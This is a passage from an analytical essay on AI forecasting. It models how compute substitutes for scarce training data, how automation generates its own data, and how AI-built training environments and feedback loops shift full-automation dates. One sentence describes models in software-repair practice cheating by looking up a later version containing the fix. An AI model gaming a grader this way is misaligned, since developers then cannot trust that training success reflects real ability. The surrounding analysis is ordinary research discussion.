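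Chai and Xiong also estimated how much compute a fixed body of text can absorb. For 500 million tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. That run takes about 43 times the compute of a well-proportioned single pass, and using more compute than that makes the model worse. In the running example, compute grows 43-fold in about 1.6 years, after which a developer with no new data would have no use for a larger run.

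The CES formula cannot represent this, because its output never falls when compute increases. But the harm from extra compute may come from the training recipe. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, their models also got worse after too many passes over the data or with too many parameters. When they raised the weight decay, a penalty that discourages a model from memorising its training text, to as much as 30 times the usual strength, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

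Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the data. They estimate that this multiple would rise to 5.17 with no limit on the number or size of the models.

A ceiling of 5.17 gives another estimate of ε, about 0.70 with equal weights. If the forecaster counts data by the compute it supports, 5.17 times the text corresponds to 27 times the compute, and ε is about 0.83. With a 5% weight on data, a ceiling of 5.17 implies an ε of about 0.35, so a forecaster cannot use an estimate of ε made with one set of weights in a model that uses another.

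Kim and colleagues report a much larger gain in mathematics. They continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and a group of eight such models scored 40.6% on average across three tests. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the small dataset because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Better settings alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

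Training recipes can also change which method appears to make better use of scarce data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which predict the next word, with diffusion models, which learn by filling in words hidden at random. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced diffusion's advantage with standard settings. When they raised the weight decay for both kinds of model, the losses were about equal. They then added hidden words to an ordinary model's training, which takes extra compute at each step, and estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

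Xu and colleagues also challenge the additive scaling law. If the data term and the model-size term simply add up, a shortage of text should raise the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. In their 20 combinations of model size and data, the shortage cost large models more. Their alternative puts the sum of the two terms inside an outer power:

loss = constant + [A ÷ N^r + B ÷ U^(r/(1+k))]^(k/r)

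N is the number of parameters, and A, B, k and r are fitted. The outer power changes how fast the loss falls but not how the inputs substitute for each other, so the elasticity depends only on the exponents inside the brackets. An earlier version, the Quanta law, fixes r at 1, which makes ε one half or slightly more. On runs with more data than any in the fit, letting r vary cut the prediction error from 0.015 to 0.006. The additive law's error was 0.031. The value of one half is therefore a rough guide, but it suggests that the additive law may overstate how easily larger models replace data.

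| Evidence | What replaces data | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents in *The Economics of AI Training Data* | Compute, if its exponent is the same | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| Qin and colleagues, single pass | Larger models | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues, as published | More training steps | 0.98 (simple) to 0.69 (complex) |
| Li and colleagues, textbook formula | More training steps | 0.88 (simple) to 0.68 (complex) |
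| Quanta law, tested by Xu and colleagues | Larger models | About 0.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, equal weights | Larger models and groups of models | 0.70 to 0.83 |

For text and images, a range of 0.5 to 0.9 covers these results, and 0.77 is a reasonable central value. None of the experiments involved practice environments, which now make up most of the new data developers buy. All except the one on mixtures had only a single, scarce kind of data available. A developer who lacks surgical records still has plenty of general text, and skills learned from that text may help with surgical tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the training data let them scale about twice as far.

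### What spending reveals

Developers' budgets give an independent check, because a developer who understands the trade-off will respond to prices. Under the CES formula, the mix of inputs that gives the most E for the money satisfies

change in (data spending ÷ compute spending) = [change in (price of data ÷ price of compute)]^(1 − ε)

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to data. At ε = 0.5, the ratio of data spending to compute spending rises by a factor of about 3.2, because the developer can make use of the cheaper compute only by buying more data. The ratio rises by a factor of 1.7 at ε = 0.77 and does not change at ε = 1. At ε = 2, it falls to a tenth of its original value, because the developer replaces data with compute.

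Economists have also modeled compute and researchers as inputs that can partly replace each other. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them in its main model, and shows how compute's share of research spending would change if the true value were different.

The figures for data are rough, but they can be used in the formula. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year, and Wing VC expects laboratories' spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold. On these figures, the ratio of data spending to compute spending stayed the same or fell by up to 40%. Over a year, cheaper chips and better algorithms cut the price of effective compute by a factor of about 3.2. If the price of data did not change, ε, the elasticity of substitution between data and compute, is between 1.0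 and 1.4. If the rising cost of a training task counts as a price increase, the range narrows to between 1.0 and 1.2.

These values are higher than those from the experiments, and there are good reasons to distrust them. The two growth rates come from different sources, and one is a forecast. Developers may also want more data than they can get, in which case low data spending would reflect a shortage rather than easy substitution. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could not produce enough training tasks of the required quality. The formula also assumes constant weights, but developers only began buying environments on a large scale after reinforcement learning took off in late 2024.

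The answer also depends on what counts as the price of compute. If the forecaster counts only cheaper chips and not better algorithms, compute becomes just 1.26 times cheaper in a year, and the same spending figures allow an ε as high as 3.2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) faced a similar measurement problem in estimating how easily compute and research staff substitute for each other at four AI companies. With compute measured directly, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes. With compute measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run, the estimate is −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. According to the paper, it is not obvious which measure is correct.

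Mechanize's claim can be tested in the same way. Erdil and colleagues call data and compute complementary, and predict that laboratories will increase spending on both in proportion. In economists' usage, complements have an ε below 1, so data should take a growing share of the budget as compute gets cheaper. If ε were 1, spending on the two would stay in proportion.

The claim and the prediction can both be right if the relative price does not change. In their example, compute per training task rises because attempts get longer, but the price stays at $15 per million tokens. With constant prices, though, spending on both inputs grows in proportion at every value of ε, so the prediction would not show that the inputs are complements. They may also be using "complements" to mean only that more of one input makes the other more valuable, which is true at any finite ε, including values far above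 1.

The warning against cheap training tasks also depends on the weights. At ε = 1, the best ratio of spending equals the ratio of the weights, so a $100 task with $2,400 of compute would be a good purchase if the weight on data were 4% but a waste if it were one half. Budgets so far do not show data taking a growing share, which counts against strong complementarity, though a shortage of good tasks would produce the same pattern. A proper test would need one developer's data and compute budgets over several years and the price of training tasks of constant quality, which no developer has published.

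### Making data with compute

The estimates above mostly describe developers who reuse data they already have. If compute can produce new data, ε is higher, and in the extreme case data is no longer a separate input. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules provided a perfect simulator and the final result provided a perfect grader, so additional compute could produce more games to learn from.

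Parts of software engineering and mathematics come close to this, because a computer can run the tests or check the proof. An environment can also produce examples for imitation, because the developer can keep the record of a model's successful attempt for other models to learn from. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees expects this use to become more important. Learning by imitation needs only one good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning has to compare several. Another interviewee suggested including some problems that the model cannot solve at first, since they become useful after more training on easier ones.

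Compute replaces data less well when the grader is poor or the tasks lack variety. A model practising software repair can look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix, and more compute then produces more examples of cheating. Erdil and colleagues warn that automatically generated training tasks are less diverse and give weaker signals than those engineers build by hand. Training on a thousand variations of one expense report may use a lot of compute without teaching the model how to handle an unusual claim.

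Results for synthetic text are mixed. Kim and colleagues had a group of eight models write new text, then trained a single model from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was one-eighth the size of the group but kept 83% of the group's improvement. Text from a single model also helped train a new model of the same size. The method worked because the mixture included real text. Training only on a model's own output can make models worse.

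Qin and colleagues used a different method, in which a small language model rewrote each document up to 16 times, for instance as questions and answers or as a table. Rewriting beat simple repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Repetition was better for models above about 190 million parameters, and Qin and colleagues extrapolate that rewriting is ineffective at 7 billion and above. The model that did the rewriting had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on other text, so some of the benefit to the smallest models may have come from outside knowledge and not from better use of the same data. Qin and colleagues also left the compute used for rewriting out of the training compute, so a forecaster estimating how well compute replaces data would have to add it.

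Rewriting existing data does not add facts missing from the original. *The Economics of AI Training Data* notes that synthetic data cannot fully replace varied real-world data for unusual cases and new domains. For example, rewriting a surgical record many times adds no information about a complication that did not occur in that surgery. A simulator can produce the complication only if somebody has already measured how the body responds.

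A forecaster can allow for synthetic data either by raising ε or by making D grow faster, but doing both counts the same compute twice. Raising ε suits domains where a program can check the work. A value of 1 or more is defensible there, although no experiment has measured it. For office work, where a grader can check some results but not others, the range from text is a better starting point. For the part of surgery that requires waiting to see whether patients recover, ε is close to zero, and a fixed lag describes the delay just as well.

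## Letting data grow out of automation itself

A forecaster who uses a lag, or a rate such as 0.5 OOMs a year, sets the growth of data in advance. But some data comes from the work being automated. An insurer keeps records of its claims and decisions, and an AI model trained on those records can settle more claims, which add to the records. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy around this loop. A second loop forms when AI systems build training environments for later AI systems.

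### How work turns into data

The model has a continuous range of work tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Total output Y combines the output yᵢ of every task i:

Y = [∫ yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ − 1))

If the cross-task elasticity σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the rest. If σ is well above 1, firms can make up for the shortage by producing more of something else. Either people or capital can do any task, where capital means AI and the machines that run it:

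yᵢ = ψᴸ × labour + ψᵢ × capital, with ψᵢ = fᵢ × Dᵢ^η

Here ψᴸ is what a unit of labour produces, which is the same for every task, and ψᵢ is what a unit of capital produces on task i. Dᵢ is the stock of data about the task, and fᵢ measures how readily that data makes capital productive. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets the returns to data. Doubling the data makes capital 15% more productive if η is 0.2 and 41% if η is 0.5.

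The data stock Dᵢ equals its starting level plus all output of task i since then. A unit of output adds the same amount of data whether a human or an AI produces it, and data never goes out of date.

Farboodi and colleagues take this form from the scaling laws for language models. They assume that compute is plentiful, so that only the data term limits performance. They also make what they call a substantial assumption, that productivity is the reciprocal of the model's loss, perhaps raised to some power. If the power is 1, η equals the exponent on data in the scaling law, which is typically 0.3 to 0.5. Their simulations use an illustrative η of 0.2.

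Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. Capital does task i when

r ÷ ψᵢ ≤ w ÷ ψᴸ

where r is the rent on a unit of capital and w is the wage. Suppose a clerk earns $50 an hour and handles ten invoices in that time, or $5 an invoice. If computing rents for $2 an hour, AI becomes the cheaper choice once it can handle one invoice every two and a half hours. If demand from other users pushes the rent up to $20, AI has to handle four an hour. A task can therefore stay with people although AI is able to do it, whereas a threshold model dates only the ability.

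### Full or partial automation

Suppose AI does two equally learnable tasks, processing claims and invoices, and has twice as much data on claims. Capital is then 2^η times as productive at claims, and firms process 2^(ση) times as many claims as invoices. If ση is below 1, this ratio is less than two, so claims data grows at a slower rate than invoice data and the proportional gap between them narrows. If ση is above 1, the gap keeps widening. At η = 0.2, the threshold is σ = 5. Firms process 7% more claims than invoices at σ = 0.5, and 2.1 times as many at σ = 5.5.

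Farboodi and colleagues prove that when σ is at most 1/η, people's share of work tasks falls towards zero, whatever the initial stocks of data. The proof is by contradiction. If people kept some tasks permanently, their work would keep adding data about those tasks, and capital's productivity at them would grow without limit. When σ is below 1, automated tasks would also become so cheap that the human tasks became the bottleneck, so wages would rise relative to the rent on capital and firms would eventually find AI cheaper. When σ is between 1 and 1/η, more capital goes to the tasks it is best at, but the data gap stays bounded, so the rent cannot grow faster than the wage for ever, and AI still becomes cheaper.

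The proof requires productivity to grow without limit as data accumulates. If AI's performance on a task levels off because some errors remain no matter how much data a developer has, people could keep doing that task indefinitely.

When σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in fᵢ, automation can stop before it reaches every task. Capital concentrates on a few data-rich tasks, which gain still more data, and capital's high value in those tasks raises its rent. Some automated tasks can go back to people. In this case, wages grow without limit. Under full automation, wages rise at first and then level off, because the people doing the remaining tasks produce the data used to automate them.

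With η between 0.3 and 0.5, automation stops before covering every task only if σ exceeds a threshold between 2 and 3.3. Takeoff models usually assume much lower values, such as Davidson's 0.67 for research. At such values AI eventually automates every task, and forecasters need to know how long that takes.

### The last tasks

Suppose for simplicity that all work tasks are alike, with ψᴸ and fᵢ equal to 1, and that the amounts of labour L and capital K are fixed. Then

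people's share of tasks = L ÷ (L + K × D^η)

and each task's yearly output, which is also the yearly addition to its data, is L + K × D^η. Once AI does most of the work, halving people's share requires D^η to double. At η = 0.2 that takes 32 times as much data, while the yearly addition only doubles. Each halving therefore takes about 16 times as long as the one before.

Farboodi and colleagues show that the same pattern holds when tasks differ. If σ is below 1/η, people's share eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1 − η)), where t is time. The exponent is −0.25 at η = 0.2 and −1 at η = 0.5. The table shows what this implies if people's share falls from 4% to 2% in ten years.

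| η | 4% to 2% | 2% to 1% | 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 years | 160 years | 2,560 years |
| 0.3 | 10 years | 50 years | 250 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

This slowdown is not visible early on, because automation advances at a nearly constant pace while the inherited stock of data is large compared with what the economy adds each year. If the stock equals ten years of current output and η is 0.2, the pace falls by more than half in about 12 years. In one simulation by Farboodi and colleagues, the slowdown becomes obvious only when AI does about 95% of tasks.

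In the basic model, capital can do every task from the start, however badly, because any amount of data gives it some productivity. People keep the last tasks because compute is more valuable on other tasks, so the long tail does not represent a late full-automation date.

### Data that helps with other tasks

In the results so far, claims data helps only with claims. Farboodi and colleagues then allow spillovers by replacing Dᵢ with a weighted sum of the data from all tasks, where the weight W(i, j) is how much data about task j helps with task i. If every task can get data from every other, directly or through a chain of limited length whose links are not vanishingly weak, full automation follows at any σ and any η. For example, data from a leading task such as software might improve automated spreadsheet work, so firms would automate more of it, and the resulting records would help with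 accounting.

This condition is hard to meet, because it fails if even one group of tasks receives nothing from the others. Farboodi and colleagues call the extent of transfer between tasks an open empirical question, and the environment suppliers whose views are on record suggest that it is fairly weak.

In the simulations where tasks are complements, stronger spillovers between tasks raise the level of automation once but don't change its later pace. Extending spillovers to a wider range of tasks has little effect because data was already balanced across tasks. Where tasks are close substitutes, wider spillovers matter much more and turn a decline in automation into a rise.

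Farboodi and colleagues also simulate an economy with a core of data-rich, closely linked tasks, such as software, and a periphery that receives little data from it. They find that strong links inside the core can delay automation elsewhere, because a more productive core attracts the capital. Their formula supports this only when σ is above 1. The productivity that capital must reach to automate peripheral tasks is proportional to the core's productivity raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If the core becomes twice as productive, this threshold rises by 41% at σ = 2 but falls by half at σ = 0.5. When tasks are complements (σ below 1), fast progress in software therefore brings peripheral tasks such as office work closer to automation. Weak links from the core to the periphery delay automation there whatever the value of σ.

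### When capital accumulates

The power law assumes a fixed stock of capital, which might hold for a few years when chip factories cannot expand. If households and firms save and invest part of what they produce, the loop behaves very differently.

When AI does nearly everything, output is about K × D^η. All output adds to data D, and a share of it adds to capital K, so K eventually grows roughly in proportion to D. The yearly addition to data is then proportional to D × D^η, or D^(1 + η). Because this exponent is above 1, each doubling of data takes less time than the last, and data in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If data and capital are growing at 10% a year, that date is 1 ÷ (η × 10%) years away, which is 50 years at η = 0.2 and 20 years at η = 0.5.

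Farboodi and colleagues prove that a path to infinite output exists when households choose how much to save, even if tasks are complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. No real economy produces infinite output, so the result means only that nothing in the model slows growth down. The proof also assumes that all tasks are alike, which rules out tasks that lag for lack of data. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption affects the share of tasks that AI does.

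A forecaster who uses only the fixed-capital version will get very long tails, while one who uses only the version with saving will get an explosion. Spending on AI computing has grown far faster than 10% a year, so a fixed stock of capital is the less realistic assumption over a decade.

### Joining the loop to a threshold model

Farboodi and colleagues' model has no training run and no automation threshold. They reason that cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the rent on capital equally for all tasks, so only data explains why AI does better at some tasks than at others. Developers in the model get data for free as a by-product of production, and every firm can use all of it.

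Some industries fit this description. Self-driving cars collect data as they drive, and Farboodi and colleagues cite a report that Meta would capture its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for training. Elsewhere, firms record little of their work and guard the records they have. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, developers pay experts for examples. Farboodi and colleagues consider this a "cold start" problem and expect that enough human labelling, or better recording of work, will eventually solve it.

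Leaving out data purchases probably makes the slowest tasks too slow in the model, where no firm earns anything from the data its work provides to others. Farboodi and colleagues show that when σ is below 1/η, a planner who counted the benefit to others would initially put more capital into data-poor tasks than the market does. A developer who pays for recordings of operations does some of what the planner would do.

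Their suggested treatment of the cold start is also the easiest place to attach a threshold:

ψᵢ = the larger of 0 and fᵢ × Dᵢ^η − hᵢ

The constant hᵢ means that AI can't do task i at all until the data for that task reaches (hᵢ ÷ fᵢ)^(1/η). Doubling hᵢ multiplies the data needed by 32 if η = 0.2 and by four if η = 0.5. Farboodi and colleagues mention this version but don't work out its results.

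To bring in compute, a forecaster can let fᵢ rise as a power of effective compute. More compute then lowers the amount of data a task needs, and the two trade off as they do when the data-compute elasticity ε is 1. For other values of ε, the forecaster can keep the CES formula for E and replace the assumed growth of D with

yearly addition to D = share of work recorded × yearly output of the task + data that developers buy or build

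Suppose hospitals hold five years' worth of recorded operations at the present recording rate, and a developer needs ten times as many. Collecting the rest will take 45 years at that rate, or four and a half if hospitals record ten times as many operations a year. The number of operations performed grows too slowly to matter much, so the date depends on the share of them that hospitals record and on purchases.

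The joined version also shows a limit on the first loop. AI's own work on a task adds data only after AI can do the task, so that data can't affect when AI first becomes able to do it. Until then, the loop can help only through recordings of people and spillovers from tasks that AI already does. For example, if AI can do the routine part of a job earlier, its work on that part may help with the rest.

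### Environments that AI builds

AI can also help developers build more data. In September 2025, Greenblatt considered the argument that AI would soon cross a critical threshold, start building good environments for itself and pull progress above its trend. He did not expect a threshold, because AI will be able to help people build mediocre environments before it can build good ones mostly alone. The benefit should therefore arrive in stages, and he already expected some of it. He had not seen much sign that using AI to build environments had sped up progress in the previous year, though he thought it hard to tell.

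Greenblatt also roughly estimated the ability required. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good environment of a new kind. An AI that did this with only suggestions from people would therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. He expected this in perhaps three years, or around late 2028. The date is not very sensitive to his guess about engineers' time. If horizons double every four months, requiring 8 hours instead of 24 brings the date forward by only about six months.

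Output of environments can rise abruptly even if AI's share of the work rises gradually. If AI does a share a of the hours that an environment takes, each person can produce up to 1 ÷ (1 − a) times as many environments. Raising AI's share from 0% to 50% can double output per person, and so can raising it from 90% to 95%. The last few hours of human work therefore matter most, and they are likely to be spent on checking, which suppliers told Barber and Denain is already one of the hardest parts to expand.

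Greenblatt concedes that AI systems generating their own training environments could make progress faster than exponential, much as AI that automates AI research could. The argument for expecting this soon is that setting and checking a problem can be easier than solving it. If the answer is easy to check, a teacher can set and mark a problem without being able to solve it quickly, or at all. An AI that can do the same could set problems slightly beyond its own ability, train on them and then become able to set harder ones.

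Outside mathematics and code, writing a grader for a training exercise takes knowledge of the field. An AI that knows little about hospital wards could write a plausible bed-allocation exercise whose grader rewards a dangerous allocation. The disagreement is about whether an AI can design useful training exercises in a field where neither it nor its developers have much experience.

Research in 2026 shows AI doing a growing part of the work of building training data and environments. *ReSyn* (2026) trains models on synthetic problems that each come with a program to check the answer. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments for everyday situations, each running on real code and a database. Models trained only in these environments improved on three benchmarks that the environments were not designed for. This is evidence that synthetic practice can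 transfer, although all three benchmarks test AI agents and none tests paid work.

Other systems go further by using a model's performance to guide the creation of new training tasks. *Agent-World* (2026) trains a model, tests it, diagnoses its weaknesses and generates new training tasks to address them, then repeats the process. *General-Agent*, from the company Prime Intellect, pairs a model that proposes training tasks with a model that attempts them. It keeps only tasks with a success rate inside a set range and uses the hard ones as the starting point for the next round. The first release covers 1,040 subject areas but has only 4,504 training tasks, or about four per area.

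Developers can also create more environments by combining existing ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) chains them so that the answer to one problem becomes the input to the next, and a program can still check the result. A hundred environments give 10,000 ordered pairs and a million ordered triples. The combinations require longer reasoning, but they add no facts about fields that the original hundred didn't cover.

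Quality control remains the weak point. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model rewrites a training task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests together, and the task enters the training pool only if the solution passes the tests. This catches broken or unsolvable tasks, but it cannot show that the tests measure the right thing, because the same model wrote both the solution and the tests and could have repeated a misunderstanding in each.

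These methods have not removed the cost of building environments by hand. *EnvACE* (August 2026) still describes fixed, executable environments as costly to build and scale, and instead trains a model partly on its own predictions of how an environment would respond. A speaker who builds environments, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, said that "humans have been really central" to the work. The speaker sells environments and so has a reason to say this, but the difficulty they described is real. Developers have to cover every kind of company, software and task in the economy, and a model can only imitate companies it has some information about.

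Broader productivity figures do not establish how strong the loop is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the company was merging eight times as many lines of code in 2026 as in 2024. He took this as an early sign of compounding gains inside AI laboratories. However, lines of code are a loose measure of progress, and the figure does not separate environments from other software.

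A forecaster who includes this loop should add only the increase in AI's share of the work, to avoid counting past help twice. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's share of the hours rises from 50% to 75% over two years. Output per person doubles, which adds about 0.15 OOMs a year to the supply. If AI's share stays at 50%, the loop adds nothing to the growth rate, however useful the help is.

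## How each choice moves the full-automation date

Using a single domain makes it hard to see how much the choice of treatment matters, because an economy can be well ahead in one kind of work and far behind in another. Suppose that a third of all work tasks are in software, a third in office administration and a third in surgery. As in the running example, AI can do 20% of the work tasks in each domain today, the rest lie along a gap of 4 OOMs, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. The domains differ only in their data, which grows at invented rates of 1 OOM a year in software, 0.5 in office administration and 0.25 in surgery.

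The table gives the year in which AI can do every work task in each domain, and the last column gives the year in which it can do half of all work tasks across the three domains. The rows with a value of ε use the CES formula with equal weights on compute and data. The lags are also invented, and the forecaster adds them after the compute threshold. The last column in the row for lags is based on the assumption that a lag postpones every remaining task in its domain by the same amount.

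| Treatment | Software | Office administration | Surgery | Half of all work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data ignored | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Lags of 0, 1 and 3 years | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2.8 |
| ε = 1 | 4 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| ε = 0.77 | 4 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 4 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| ε = 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.6 |

Full automation arrives when the last domain finishes, so the surgery column gives its date, and progress in software cannot make up for unfinished surgical tasks. The choice of treatment moves that date by up to 12 years, from year 4 to year 16, but moves the date of half automation by little more than one year. Half automation depends on the average across domains, so fast domains offset slow ones. At ε = 0, AI reaches the halfway point when it can do 71% of software tasks, 46% of office tasks and 33% of surgical tasks.

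The size of the last domain does not affect the full-automation date. If software were 60% of all work tasks, office administration 35% and surgery 5%, then at ε = 0 AI could do 98% of tasks in year 8, but the remaining 2% would still take until year 16. Dividing the economy into more domains also tends to give a later date, because a finer division is more likely to isolate one that is slow to automate.

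The row for lags looks mild next to the rows below it mostly because it assumes more data. At ε = 0, AI could fully automate surgery in year 7 only if surgical data grew by 0.57 OOMs a year, more than twice the rate in the example. A forecaster can compare the treatments fairly by subtracting the compute date from the CES date, which gives the lag that a value of ε implies. For surgery, this lag is 2.4 years at ε = 1, 8 years at 0.77 and 12 years at 0. Some surgeons could say whether eight years of collecting data sounds right, though few could say whether ε is 0.77.

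### When compute growth stops mattering

Once data is scarce enough, the growth rate of compute has little effect on the full-automation date, though disputes about compute-based forecasts are usually about that rate. The next table gives the date for the same three domains at three rates of compute growth.

| Treatment | 0.5 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year | 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data ignored | 8 | 4 | 2 |
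| Three-year lag for surgery | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| ε = 0.77 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| ε = 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

At ε = 1, the full-automation date is as sensitive to compute as it is when the forecaster ignores data. At ε = 0.77, quadrupling the growth rate of compute brings the date forward by about seven months. A forecaster who believes the lower rows should focus mainly on forecasting surgical data.

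Scarce data also magnifies the effect of uncertainty about the gap. If data is ignored, each extra OOM in the gap adds one year. At ε = 0 it adds four, because surgical data takes four years to grow tenfold, so Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs becomes 4 to 32 years. The gap also depends on the top threshold. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's best guess is a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if training AI that can do everything takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it takes 10³⁸ or more. A simulation that draws the gap and the threshold independently will include combinations that he considers unlikely.

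No published forecast seems to have run a compute-based model with and without a data constraint and reported both dates, so there is nothing to check these results against. Users of *GATE* can change the returns to research, the limits on hardware efficiency and the requirements for full automation, but it has no setting for data. Davidson came closest in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He ran his model many times with randomly drawn inputs, then adjusted the resulting probabilities by hand, partly because the model ignores some frictions in developing and deploying AI, but he did not separate data from the other frictions. Farboodi and colleagues vary the assumptions about data, but their model has no compute thresholds.

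### When the first domains speed up the others

In the tables so far, each domain's data grows independently of what happens in other domains. That is probably too pessimistic about surgery, because AI that can do all software work could also build surgical simulators. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute and data.

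Suppose that automating software in year 4 doubles the growth of surgical data, from 0.25 to 0.5 OOMs a year. At ε = 0, surgical data has grown by 1 OOM by year 4. The remaining 3 OOMs take six years instead of 12, so full automation moves from year 16 to year 10. At ε = 1, the combined input E has grown by 2.5 OOMs by year 4, and its growth rate rises from 0.625 to 0.75 OOMs a year. The remaining 1.5 OOMs take two years, so full automation moves only from year 6.4 to year 6.0. The table compares this with a loop in which automating software doubles the growth of compute and leaves surgical data alone.

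| ε | No feedback | Growth of surgical data doubles in year 4 | Growth of compute doubles in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.77 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 14.8 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 16 |

The less compute can replace data, the less extra compute helps and the more extra data helps. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the one before it. They multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop, so a single weak link weakens the whole loop. In the CES formula with equal weights, a 1% increase in compute always raises E by 0.5% if ε = 1. If ε = 0.5, the same increase raises E for surgery by only about 0.001% in year 4, when compute has grown 10,000-fold and surgical data tenfold.

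Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve AI algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop through algorithms could be strong while the broad capabilities gain little from it. This happens in the right-hand column for any ε of 0.77 or less, where software advances quickly but surgery is fully automated no sooner than it would have been anyway.

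Doubling the growth rate of surgical data is a strong assumption, because the stock of data then multiplies by 3.2 every year instead of 1.8. A more modest loop would double the amount of new data collected each year without changing its growth rate. At ε = 0, this moves the date for surgery from year 16 to year 14.8. A claim that AI "doubles the output of environments" could mean either of these, and the resulting dates are almost five years apart.

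### Feedback with lags

Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, partly because there is so much code to learn from. A delay in automating software can then delay all later automation. Suppose software needs 3 more OOMs of compute and every other domain needs 6. Compute grows by 1 OOM a year until AI can do all software work, and by 2 OOMs a year after that. Without any lag, software is fully automated after 3 years and the remaining 3 OOMs take another 1.5, so full automation takes 4.5 years.

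If software alone has a one-year lag, it finishes in year 4. Compute keeps growing at the slower rate until then, and its remaining 2 OOMs take one more year, so full automation comes in year 5, half a year later than without the lag. If every other domain also has a one-year serial lag, full automation moves to year 6. This second lag adds a full year because there is no later step that progress during the lag could shorten. It would add no delay if developers started the other domains' data projects today and finished them within five years.

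The cost of the software lag follows a simple rule:

delay to the end = software lag × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up is the factor by which compute growth rises once AI can do all software work. A lag delays full automation by half its length if the speed-up is 2, and by nine-tenths if it is 10. These fractions hold for lags of up to three years in this example, because in three years compute would cover all 6 OOMs even at the slower rate.

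Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months of AI taking over all AI research, assuming that the returns to research stay at their estimated historical levels and no other bottleneck appears. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual increase at roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. Compute growth could double without self-sustaining acceleration, since companies would still be spending more on chips, but nobody has shown that it will.

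### Choosing a treatment for each domain

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the data constraint varies substantially across domains, which is a reason not to use one treatment for the whole economy. Treating domains separately also saves work, because the domains that finish early need only rough estimates. If surgery is likely to finish around year 12, it hardly matters whether office administration finishes in year 5 or year 7. The exception is a domain such as software, which needs a more careful estimate because automating it speeds up the others.

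A reasonable first step is to calculate each domain's date from compute alone, then ask people who know the domain what would still be missing on that date. Their answers suggest whether to ignore that domain's data and environment costs, add them as delays, or treat them as substitutable inputs.

| What is missing on the compute date | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that past trends did not already supply | Leave data out | Software over the next few years |
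| Time that money cannot shorten | Fixed lag, with a start date | Following patients after an operation |
| Examples or graders that more compute could partly replace | CES formula, with ε and a weight | Office administration |
| Records that AI's own work will produce | CES formula, with data growth that rises after earlier automation | Unusual insurance claims |
| Knowledge that nobody has found a way to record | No date, with a probability that someone finds a way | Some kinds of expert judgement |

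The case for leaving data out is strongest for skills that models learn from general material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports an analysis of whether developers could train a model in 2030 with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. This increase is 4 OOMs, as in the running example, but in physical compute. The analysis found that data would probably not be a binding constraint, because online text is growing and there are vast amounts of images, audio and video. That finding concerns the amount of material available for one very large training run, and does not establish that the material includes graded operations.

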